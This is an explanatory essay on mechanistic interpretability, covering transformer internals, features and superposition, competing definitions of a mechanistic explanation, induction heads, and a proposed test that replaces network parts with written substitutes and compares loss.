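# What counts as mechanistic understanding of a neural network, and the test of editing and rewriting its internals

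## The parts of a neural network and the terms used to describe them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. A neural network, such as the model behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that chains together a very large number of simple arithmetic operations. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it and record every intermediate result while it runs. The arithmetic of each unit is simple and exactly known, as Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains, but nobody can say why it produces the network's behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron. Even with all of it, a researcher would struggle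 to predict the model's response to a new prompt.

Neural networks are hard to understand because of how people make them. Nobody knows how to directly write a program that classifies photographs or translates well, but people can set up a process that finds one. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Chris Olah, whose research shaped much of the field, described its question as how these models do things that we do not know how to do.

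### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of layers, and a layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each one by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a constant $b$ therefore outputs

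$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay the same across inputs, while the activations change with each one. Editing an activation therefore affects only a single run, whereas an edited weight affects every run until someone changes it back.

The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions or even trillions of them. Training, rather than a person, sets their values. It starts with random values and has the model predict the next word of a text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

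Training reduces the loss, which is the average penalty for the model's prediction errors. For language models, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Ordinary training keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not people can follow the resulting layout. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the work resembles growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

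### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. From there on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

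$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far. The stream does no processing itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between all the layers. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can isolate what one part added and subtract it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

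Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can draw on, which produces proportions that sum to one. It then mixes "value" vectors from those positions in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. Where a head gets information is thus separate from what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues studied models with one attention layer and no MLP layers. In these models, a head could raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens based on the current token and an earlier one.

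MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, also called feedforward layers) work on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the stream's vector into a longer one, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and $W_2$ compresses the result back to the stream's size. People usually call the entries of the longer vector the transformer's neurons, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Roughly, attention heads mostly route information, while MLP layers often transform it or retrieve facts. Researchers have also taken longer to make progress on analyzing MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their 2021 work and called their lack of progress on them a major weakness.

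### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a layer, such as 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A single neuron is the special case in which the sum uses only one number. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) developed much of this vocabulary in *Zoom In* while studying InceptionV1, an image classifier. Their examples of features include curves, floppy ears and car wheels.

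The word "feature" is hard to define. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, considers several definitions and finds fault with most. Requiring a feature to be a property that people can articulate excludes anything a network represents that humans have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. He leans towards defining features as the independent units that a representation decomposes into, but concedes that this definition is fuzzier.

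A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining earlier features that detect wheels in the lower part of its input area and car windows in the upper part. The circuit's connections are the weights between these features, and Olah and colleagues could read the arrangement from them. In a language model, the same neuron may have different roles at different tokens, so *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts one neuron at two token positions as two separate nodes of a circuit.

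Ablation means removing a part's contribution to see what changes. The crudest method is to set the part's output to zero, but later layers may never receive that value in normal operation, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the missing contribution. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. A third method is to run the model on a different input, record the part's activation, and substitute it into the original run. With any of these methods, a small effect does not prove that the part was doing nothing. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which other components took over the function of the ablated part.

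### Why neurons are hard to read one at a time

If every neuron stood for a single feature, a researcher could label the neurons and then read each weight as the relationship between two features. Some neurons do stand for a single feature, but many don't. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To look for a common element, they generated images that strongly activate the neuron. These showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, with no subtle resemblance between them.

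Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between them hard to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually.

Language models seem to be worse in this respect than image models. The LessWrong forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanation captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Some of that failure is surely due to GPT-4, since a neuron may have one meaning that a short description misses. But the post also cites a 2020 study in which people inspected the neurons of a small language model directly and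 found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.

The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A small case shows how this can work at all. Take a layer with only two activations and give it three features, as directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

When feature 1 is present alone, the layer holds $(1, 0)$. Projecting this onto the three feature directions gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU in the next layer sets the negative values to zero. The network has then recovered the values of three features from two numbers. When features 1 and 2 occur together, however, the layer holds $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the projection for each is only about 0.5. The scheme works well if features rarely coincide. The first activation changes with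 all three features, so it is polysemantic.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for far more features. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, which is often good enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing space, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a polysemantic network in this picture as a compressed version of a larger hypothetical network in which every neuron has a single concept.

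How far real networks follow this picture is less settled than the geometry. In InceptionV1, one layer has a neuron that cleanly detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This fits the idea of saving space, since cars and dog heads seldom fill the same patch of an image. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied the effect in very small networks, reports further signs of it in larger ones, such as the extreme polysemanticity of neurons in the first MLP layer of language models. It describes superposition as likely to carry over to real models, but the specific geometry as much less certain. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features.

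There is also recent evidence that researchers dismissed neurons too quickly. Arora and colleagues tested how few neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, are enough to make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They kept a chosen set of MLP neurons, mean-ablated the rest, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb form. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, which made the circuit as compact as those they got from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to separate features. Much of the improvement came from using activations before $W_2$ mixes the neurons together. Circuits built from these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP layer's output, which earlier comparisons had used.

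The result covers simple template sentences, and even a small circuit may be hard to interpret, because each of the 200 neurons may have other functions in other contexts. The result still weakens the claim that neurons are useless as units of analysis. However, labels given to individual neurons are unlikely to hold on every input.

### The comparison with reverse-engineering software

People in the field often compare their aim to reverse engineering software. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that few people can read. Reverse engineers work backwards from the binary to something like the source. Olah matches the parts of this analogy to neural networks as follows.

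| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture, such as the transformer |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

The analogy is most useful for explaining how anyone could understand a system with so many possible inputs. Nobody can test every input to a network or an operating system, yet people do come to understand operating systems, because they can study the code, which is a finite description, instead of every input and output. The analogy also explains why the field focuses so much on features. A weight means little until the reader knows what the activations it connects represent, just as an instruction such as `y = x + 5` means little until the reader knows what `x` and `y` stand for.

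The comparison with compiled programs fits less well in other places. Compiled programs usually keep one thing in each byte of memory, whereas superposition would scatter a variable across many locations and put many variables in each. A more basic difference is that a binary once had source code, while training goes straight from an objective to parameters with nothing like source code in between, as Olah notes in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Someone reverse engineering a network therefore can't assume, as they could with a binary, that a person once had a reason for each routine. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models that follow different procedures for variations of the same task, and models with many separate clusters of components that all do the same thing, so a short, tidy program equivalent to the whole network may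 not exist.

The standard of success for reverse-engineering software is fairly clear, because an engineer can compile the recovered code and run it next to the original. For neural networks, researchers disagree about which explanations count as mechanistic, since "internal parts" could mean single weights, directions, attention heads or entire layers. They also disagree about what would show that such an explanation is right.

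## What makes an explanation mechanistic and fine-grained

Researchers use several technical definitions of "mechanistic", and work that meets one can fail another. The definitions differ mainly in whether an explanation has to establish causes and how much of the path from input to output it has to cover. Most of them leave open the separate question of how small the explanation's parts have to be.

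### The original meaning

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The opening article, *Zoom In*, set out to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Olah later explained that he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which dominated research on image classifiers at the time. A saliency method estimates how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and highlights the pixels that matter most. For a photograph of a car, it might highlight the wheels. It doesn't show what the network does with the wheels, which the Circuits researchers tried to learn by reading the weights between wheel, window and car neurons.

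Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in 2021. They described it as an attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might turn a binary back into readable source code. This definition covers any work that recovers part of the computation in a form people can read. It excludes saliency maps and tests of a model's answers, since neither recovers any computation. Taken literally, it also excludes the early work on InceptionV1, which isn't a transformer.

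Later definitions dropped that restriction. The organisers of a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability wrote of reverse engineering the algorithms of neural networks in general, "often" by examining weights and activations. The word "often" allows for other methods. Neither definition specifies what evidence would show that the network runs the recovered algorithm.

### Causes, descriptions and complete paths

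Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical definition requires causal evidence. It covers research that discovers the causal mechanisms behind all or part of the change from input to output, at the level of the network's intermediate representations. A causal mechanism here is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction in layer 10 makes a model write "are" rather than "is". To meet the definition, the researcher has to change the activation along that direction and see the verb change. Finding that the direction is active on plural subjects isn't enough.

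Tests that only compare prompts with answers don't give a mechanistic explanation, even if they are well controlled. For example, if changing "parents" to "parent" in the prompt changes the verb in the output, the test shows that the noun affects the verb, but it doesn't examine how the network gets from one to the other.

Purely correlational studies of a model's internals don't qualify either. In a typical one, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to read some property from the activations, such as whether a noun is plural. A successful probe suggests that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Probes can even mislead researchers about what the model has learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, without careful experimental design, many probes seemed to find more information in random embeddings than in learned ones.

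The broad technical definition covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations. This includes probes, maps of how a model arranges its representations, and lists of the inputs that activate a neuron. It excludes little besides black-box testing. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this loosening may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its components, and they observe that current work rarely mentions causality. They also describe two cultural senses of the term, which depend on who did the research. The broad definition is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to how much a study explains, because a researcher can describe a layer's geometry in great detail without knowing whether the next layer uses it.

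Some researchers on causal methods instead require a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs through its intermediate representations. By this standard, even a careful experiment on one component is only part of an explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this requirement excludes most early work in the field, and that few researchers have adopted it so far. A complete causal account of a complex system may also be too long for anyone to follow. The usual answer to this problem is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler causal model can faithfully replace a more detailed one.

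### Definitions by direction, aim and ability

ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue on the LessWrong forum, began from a definition based on the direction of the work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the term for "bottom-up or reverse engineering approaches". These generally match low-level components, such as neurons or circuits, to components of an algorithm that people can understand, and then work upward to an overall understanding. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, said that he felt pretty on board with this.

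The definition excludes work that starts from a human concept and looks for it in the network. For example, researchers can find a direction that corresponds to honesty, push the activations along it, and observe that the model's answers change. This experiment is arguably mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, because it is causal and concerns an internal representation. But it isn't bottom-up, because nobody has worked out which components compute the direction or what later components do with it. Greenblatt still found higher-level methods promising, along with methods that use a model's internals without any understanding of them.

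*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines the field by its goal, which is to "completely specify" a network's computation, potentially in a form as explicit as pseudocode. The review distinguishes this from behavioural work on inputs and outputs, attributional work such as saliency, and concept-based work such as the honesty example. The goal is broad enough that a study of a single neuron can count as a step towards it, but it would be an extremely strict standard for finished explanations. Because the weights and architecture already specify the computation completely, the definition also needs the qualification, which Bereska and Gavves include elsewhere, that people must be able to understand the result.

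We can also define understanding as an ability, so that a person understands a network to the extent that they can use knowledge of its mechanisms for tasks such as predicting a failure or removing an unwanted behaviour. This excludes accurate accounts that nobody can use, and changes that work without any knowledge of the mechanism, such as retraining a model on new examples until the unwanted behaviour stops. Partial and coarse explanations can qualify if they are good enough for the task. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a similar view of how to divide a network into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how closely it mirrors a single "real" structure. The drawback is that whether someone understands a network depends on the task, since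 the same knowledge may be enough to change one behaviour but useless for ruling out another.

### Four conditions for a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the most detailed definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They consider an explanation valid as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

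A "model-level" explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the software around it. A language model only returns probabilities for the next token. A product built on it also has a method for choosing a token from those probabilities, and may have a search tool, automated prompts or several models that call each other. Explaining such a system's performance by reading the reasoning it writes before answering is therefore not mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this boundary as an accident of the field's history, since a causal study of whole systems is conceivable. They concede that a model-level explanation may not be enough where the behaviour depends on how several models interact.

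An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the model. An everyday counterexample is the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Each step in this explanation causes the next, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. Requiring explanations to be ontic excludes convenient fictions, even those that help people predict what a network will do.

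A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with several other ways of answering a "why" question:

- A statistical explanation relies on correlation. Shark attacks help to predict ice cream sales, but only because hot weather plausibly contributes to both.
- A telic explanation gives a purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood.
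- A nomological explanation cites a general law. A metal rod expands when heated because all metals do. The mechanistic version is that its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average spacing between them.

A telic explanation of a neuron would be that its purpose is to help the model recognise cars. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the neuron does this.

The remaining condition, falsifiability, requires an explanation to make testable predictions (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *Evaluating Explanations*). For example, "this neuron detects cars" predicts that the neuron will stay inactive on pictures of dogs. Many such labels would be refuted by the neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to several different things.

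The ontic condition is the hardest to check, because researchers can't observe a network's features directly and have to infer them from activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, so that a probe can read it. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. And inserting the pattern into a run on a different input must be able to make the model treat that input as having the property.

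In a comment on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq posted a thought experiment which suggests that these criteria may not be enough. His hypothetical model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty draw whatever those numbers describe. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might well find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", but those layers compute only with the fifty numbers. Someone who set the numbers by hand could get a drawing of a unicorn, even if the model had never seen one in training.

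A "giraffe" feature could plausibly pass all three of Harding's criteria even though it isn't one of the variables in the algorithm. It carries information about the request, removing it would spoil the drawing, and inserting it would produce a giraffe.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that the example suits a model with one task better than a language model, which can do a huge number of tasks but does only roughly one of them on any given input. There is also some experimental evidence that sparse autoencoders pick up more than patterns in the text. Sam Marks, a researcher in the discussion, reported that he and his collaborators had trained them on a small language model, Pythia-70m, and again on the same model with randomised weights. With random weights, most features were active on more than 10% of tokens in no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones only responded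 to particular tokens. The features from the trained model looked much better. This shows that the autoencoders respond to something the model learned, but not that the model computes with those particular features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that there may be no direct test for whether a feature is real. They rely instead on an argument from the philosophy of science that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and its representations hold up under intervention, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were far from the truth. They therefore ask for more than matching outputs. Two programs can return the same answers by different steps, so they call an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer.

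Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions also don't determine which of two rival explanations to accept. Their paper *Evaluating Explanations* describes two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid mechanistic explanations of the same model, although the proposed mechanisms contradict each other. They present causal-mechanistic explanation as part of what active researchers already do, but if "no gaps" means that the causal chain has to run all the way from input to output, much of the field's best-known work doesn't qualify.

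### How fine an explanation should be

An explanation can be causal and internal but still coarse. If a researcher replaces the output of an entire layer and the model's answer changes, the layer plays a causal role, but the result doesn't show what happens inside the layer. A fine-grained explanation identifies smaller parts and what each one contributes. The table below illustrates this with invented claims about verb agreement, where a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the parents".

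| Level of description | What an explanation might claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-model behaviour | The model prefers "are" after plural subjects | How it does this |
| Layers | Replacing layer 10's output with its output for "the parent" reverses the preference | Which parts of the layer matter |
| Attention heads | One head copies the subject's number to the position before the verb | How the head finds the subject |
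| Features | A "plural subject" direction raises the score of "are" | Which weights produce the direction, and whether it has other effects |
| Weights | Every multiplication between the prompt and the two scores | What any of the numbers stand for |

David Marr's levels of analysis, from his 1982 work on vision, separate the kind of question being asked from the size of the parts being studied. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out the procedure. For a program that sorts names, the computational description is that it puts them in alphabetical order, the algorithmic description might be that it repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and the implementation description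 covers the circuits and voltages that carry out the swaps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a neural network's matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them at the implementation level, where people already have essentially complete formal knowledge. Understanding is missing at Marr's other two levels, and they want explanations detailed enough that someone could in principle write them as a program and run it. Marr's levels don't correspond exactly to the rows of the table. A claim about a head or a feature can be algorithmic if it gives that part a role in a procedure, and describing smaller parts doesn't automatically make a description algorithmic.

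The most detailed description of a network's computation is a poor explanation. For any input $x$ with output $y$, anyone can write down every arithmetic step the network $f$ performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. It arguably meets all four of their conditions. It concerns the model, refers to quantities that really exist in it, has no gaps, and makes claims that anyone can check. But for a model with eight billion parameters, it would include billions of multiplications for a single token, and each new prompt would need a new explanation.

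The trace lacks compression. A good explanation should replace many separate facts with a few that generate them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pendulum. Recording its position over time takes endless measurements, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce them. Not every compression explains something, though. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

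Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a formula that makes the cost of extra detail explicit. They score an explanation $E$ by

$$hv(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $P(x_T \mid E)$ is the probability that $E$ assigns to the observed data and $k(E)$ is a measure of the explanation's complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that generates it. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if it is at a local maximum of this score, which means that no small edit improves it.

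With logarithms to base 2, both terms are in bits. Suppose a researcher splits the "plural subject" feature into one feature for people and one for things, and the extra detail takes 40 bits to state. If the split makes the observed activations $2^{60}$ times more probable, the score rises by 20. If it makes them only $2^{10}$ times more probable, the score falls by 30, so the coarser explanation is better. The formula is hard to use on a real network because no program can compute the length of the shortest program in every case, and other measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently.

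AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes a serious argument against stopping early, though. Much of a model's complexity, it argues, handles cases that no simple rule covers. A simplified explanation loses those cases, and they are often the ones in which the risks arise. The article concludes that mechanistic interpretability as a whole may be too ambitious. It seems safer to conclude only that how much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to nudge a model towards a different style of writing can ignore rare exceptions, but someone who wants a guarantee that it will never do a particular thing has to account for them.

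Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar position, drawing on the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. They add that people also have to choose a metric for precision. An explanation that is accurate to within 1% of a model's average loss could still be wrong about every case that matters to a particular user.

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct set of parts. In biology, a neuron's firing is a simple step in one mechanism and a complicated process in another, which involves the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither account is more mechanistic than the other. Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue in neural networks. Depending on the experimenter's choices, they find a small set of broad features or a larger set of narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose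 between them. On Williams and colleagues' view, both sets could be legitimate, though people usually take the difference as a sign that the true features are still to be found.

This argument is persuasive about grain, but it doesn't mean that all divisions are equally good. Someone could predict the unicorn from Bushnaq's fifty numbers but not from a list of animal features.

### Induction heads as a test case

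An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Given "ABABA", where each letter is a token, the model should predict "B". In the standard account, two heads in different layers do this together.

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it, and adds information about that previous token to the residual stream. Both Bs now carry the information "preceded by A".
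2. At the last position, the induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the current token, A. The query matches keys that contain "preceded by A".
3. The head therefore attends mainly to the two Bs. Its value vectors carry the identity of the tokens there, and it adds this to the stream at the last position.
4. The addition raises the score of "B" as the next token.

To see how sharply the head can select, suppose a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0. Attention turns the scores $s_i$ into proportions with the formula $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$.

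| Position | Token | Added by the earlier head | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no previous token | 0 | 0.9% |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | 4 | 48.7% |
| 3 | A | "preceded by B" | 0 | 0.9% |
| 4 | B | "preceded by A" | 4 | 48.7% |
| 5 | A | "preceded by B" | 0 | 0.9% |

About 97% of the attention goes to the Bs. The procedure doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it also works on random tokens the model has never seen together. The order of the layers matters, because the keys have to contain something an earlier head wrote.

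The account of induction heads is clearly mechanistic interpretability under the broad technical definition, which even a picture of where the heads attend would satisfy. Saphra and Wiegreffe also use induction heads as their example of the narrow definition, since the account gives causes at the level of intermediate representations. It fits Greenblatt's definition well too, because each head corresponds to one step of an algorithm that people can understand.

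Whether an explanation meets the reverse-engineering definition depends on the model. According to Nanda's summary in the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, the 2021 work decoded an induction algorithm from the parameters of two heads. It did not show that induction was all the heads did, because the algorithm was only one of the terms that appeared when the researchers multiplied out the matrices. Later work found heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but identified them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, which is much weaker evidence about how those heads work.

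This account is unfinished if an explanation must trace the complete path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it doesn't explain how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, or how it gets from attending to the earlier occurrences to predicting "B". Step 4 above skips the later layers, which can strengthen, weaken or override what the head added. For the same reason, the account of induction heads contributes to Bereska and Gavves's complete specification but falls far short of it.

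Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions give a less clear-cut answer. The account is model-level, and it refers to real heads. It is easy to falsify, because the induction head should stop attending to the Bs if a researcher removes the earlier head's contribution. Whether the account has gaps depends on what it is supposed to explain. It can give a full causal explanation of why the induction head attends to positions 2 and 4, given what the earlier head wrote. But as an explanation of why the model outputs "B", it has the gaps that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. People who disagree about whether induction heads are "explained" may have different phenomena in mind.

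A deeper disagreement is over whether the account is right about the heads. In the 2023 dialogue, Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads whose behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction. Nanda himself listed many variants of the behaviour. Some heads match stretches of text longer than a single token, and some handle cases where A has come before both B and C. Shlegeris at first guessed that strict induction might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda thought this was far too low and proposed replacing the heads with a few lines of code that do strict induction, then measuring how much of the damage from mean ablation the code undoes. By that standard, Shlegeris guessed 10–20%, which Greenblatt found about right given his team's earlier experiments.

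These were informal estimates, and Greenblatt expected the figure to vary with the model. If they are roughly right, an account of the heads can be causal, bottom-up and correct on simple repeated text but still leave out most of what they contribute on ordinary text. This gap emerged from a proposal to replace the heads with code and measure how much performance the model loses, and none of the definitions would have revealed it.

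## The test of erasing and rewriting parts of a model

Nanda proposed replacing induction heads with a few lines of code and measuring how much worse the model performs. In a much more demanding version of this test, a researcher erases a large part of a trained network, writes a substitute based on an explanation of how that part works, and checks whether the model still performs about as well. If the explanation misses something important, the substitute should do worse than the original part.

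### Where the proposal comes from

No one person seems to have come up with the idea, and the people who have stated it disagree about how much of the model one has to rewrite and how.

Lucius Bushnaq gave one of the strictest versions of this test in 2023, in a collection of opinions on whether interpretability researchers should publish their work. He thought the field was far below the level of understanding needed to align AI systems properly or detect deception in them. Roughly, he said, people would probably have to be able to write a language model by hand in the programming language C, without any numerical optimisation, that performed about as well as GPT-2. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is far weaker than current models.

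The task would be easy without the condition about numerical optimisation, which rules out training and any other automatic search for good parameter values. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023), a programming tutorial, builds a working GPT in 60 lines of code, but it loads the weights that OpenAI trained. With random weights, the same code would still run, but it would produce gibberish. Nearly all of GPT-2's information about language is in its weights, and Bushnaq's programmer would have to supply that information as well as the code.

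Bushnaq's standard doesn't refer to any particular network, though, so someone could meet it with a program that works quite differently from GPT-2 but performs about as well. That would be an enormous achievement, but it would show that somebody understands one way to produce language, not how a given trained model does it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, start from an existing network instead. They say the field's greatest ambition is to rewrite neural networks completely in a form that people can understand more easily, while keeping their behaviour and performance. Their own experiment targeted only one layer of a small language model.

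They also name two precursors. In "microscope AI", which Hubinger described in 2019, people would study a network to find out what it has learned, then act on those insights instead of using the network directly. In "imitative generalisation", which Barnes described in 2021, an optimiser would adjust a network together with human-readable notes about it. Both are meant to turn what a network has learned into something people can read, but neither involves erasing part of a network and putting a written substitute in its place.

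A forum post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, applies the test to features. Researchers would explain when features are active, use the explanations to simulate the activations, and substitute the simulated values for the real ones without making the model worse. The post treats this as a measure on which the field can improve gradually, but concedes that it isn't watertight. It also claims that the strongest available measures give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to work with weaker ones. The post doesn't list those measures or any results, so this claim is an informed opinion. The 2023 dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues opens with a milder complaint, that existing work fails to explain much of models' performance.

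### The terms of the test

"Rewrite it and see if it still works" leaves a lot open. A definite version of the test could go as follows.

1. Choose a part $P$ of the network and identify its inputs and outputs. For an MLP layer, these are the vectors that it reads from the residual stream and adds back to it.
2. Write an explanation $E$ of how $P$ turns its inputs into its outputs. It can consist of prose, equations or pseudocode, but people must be able to follow it.
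3. Erase $P$. A writer who has $E$, but has neither $P$'s weights nor a record of its outputs, produces a replacement $R$ that accepts the same inputs and returns outputs of the same form.
4. Run the model with $P$ and then with $R$ on text that nobody used to develop $E$, and compare the average losses.
5. The explanation passes if the loss rises by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which the researchers fixed in advance:

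$$L_{\text{rewrite}} - L_{\text{original}} \le \varepsilon.$$

The test restricts the writer because anyone with access to the weights could copy the part back in and pass. It also requires that people can follow $E$, because an "explanation" that lists every weight would allow the same copying.

The writer can be a person, a program or another language model. Paulo and Belrose used a language model, which makes it possible to test thousands of explanations but makes the results harder to interpret. If the replacement works badly, the writer may have misapplied a good explanation. A capable writer can also hide gaps in an explanation by filling them from its own knowledge. Suppose the explanation is only that a part "handles French verb endings". A model that already knows French could produce a decent replacement from this, even though the explanation doesn't describe how the original part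 works.

The test's result can also depend on the choice of text. A few lines of code for strict induction should do very well on repeated random tokens, but probably much worse on ordinary text. But rare failures barely affect the average loss on ordinary text. If a replacement adds 10 to the loss on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.001. Someone who cares about those rare tokens needs to test them separately.

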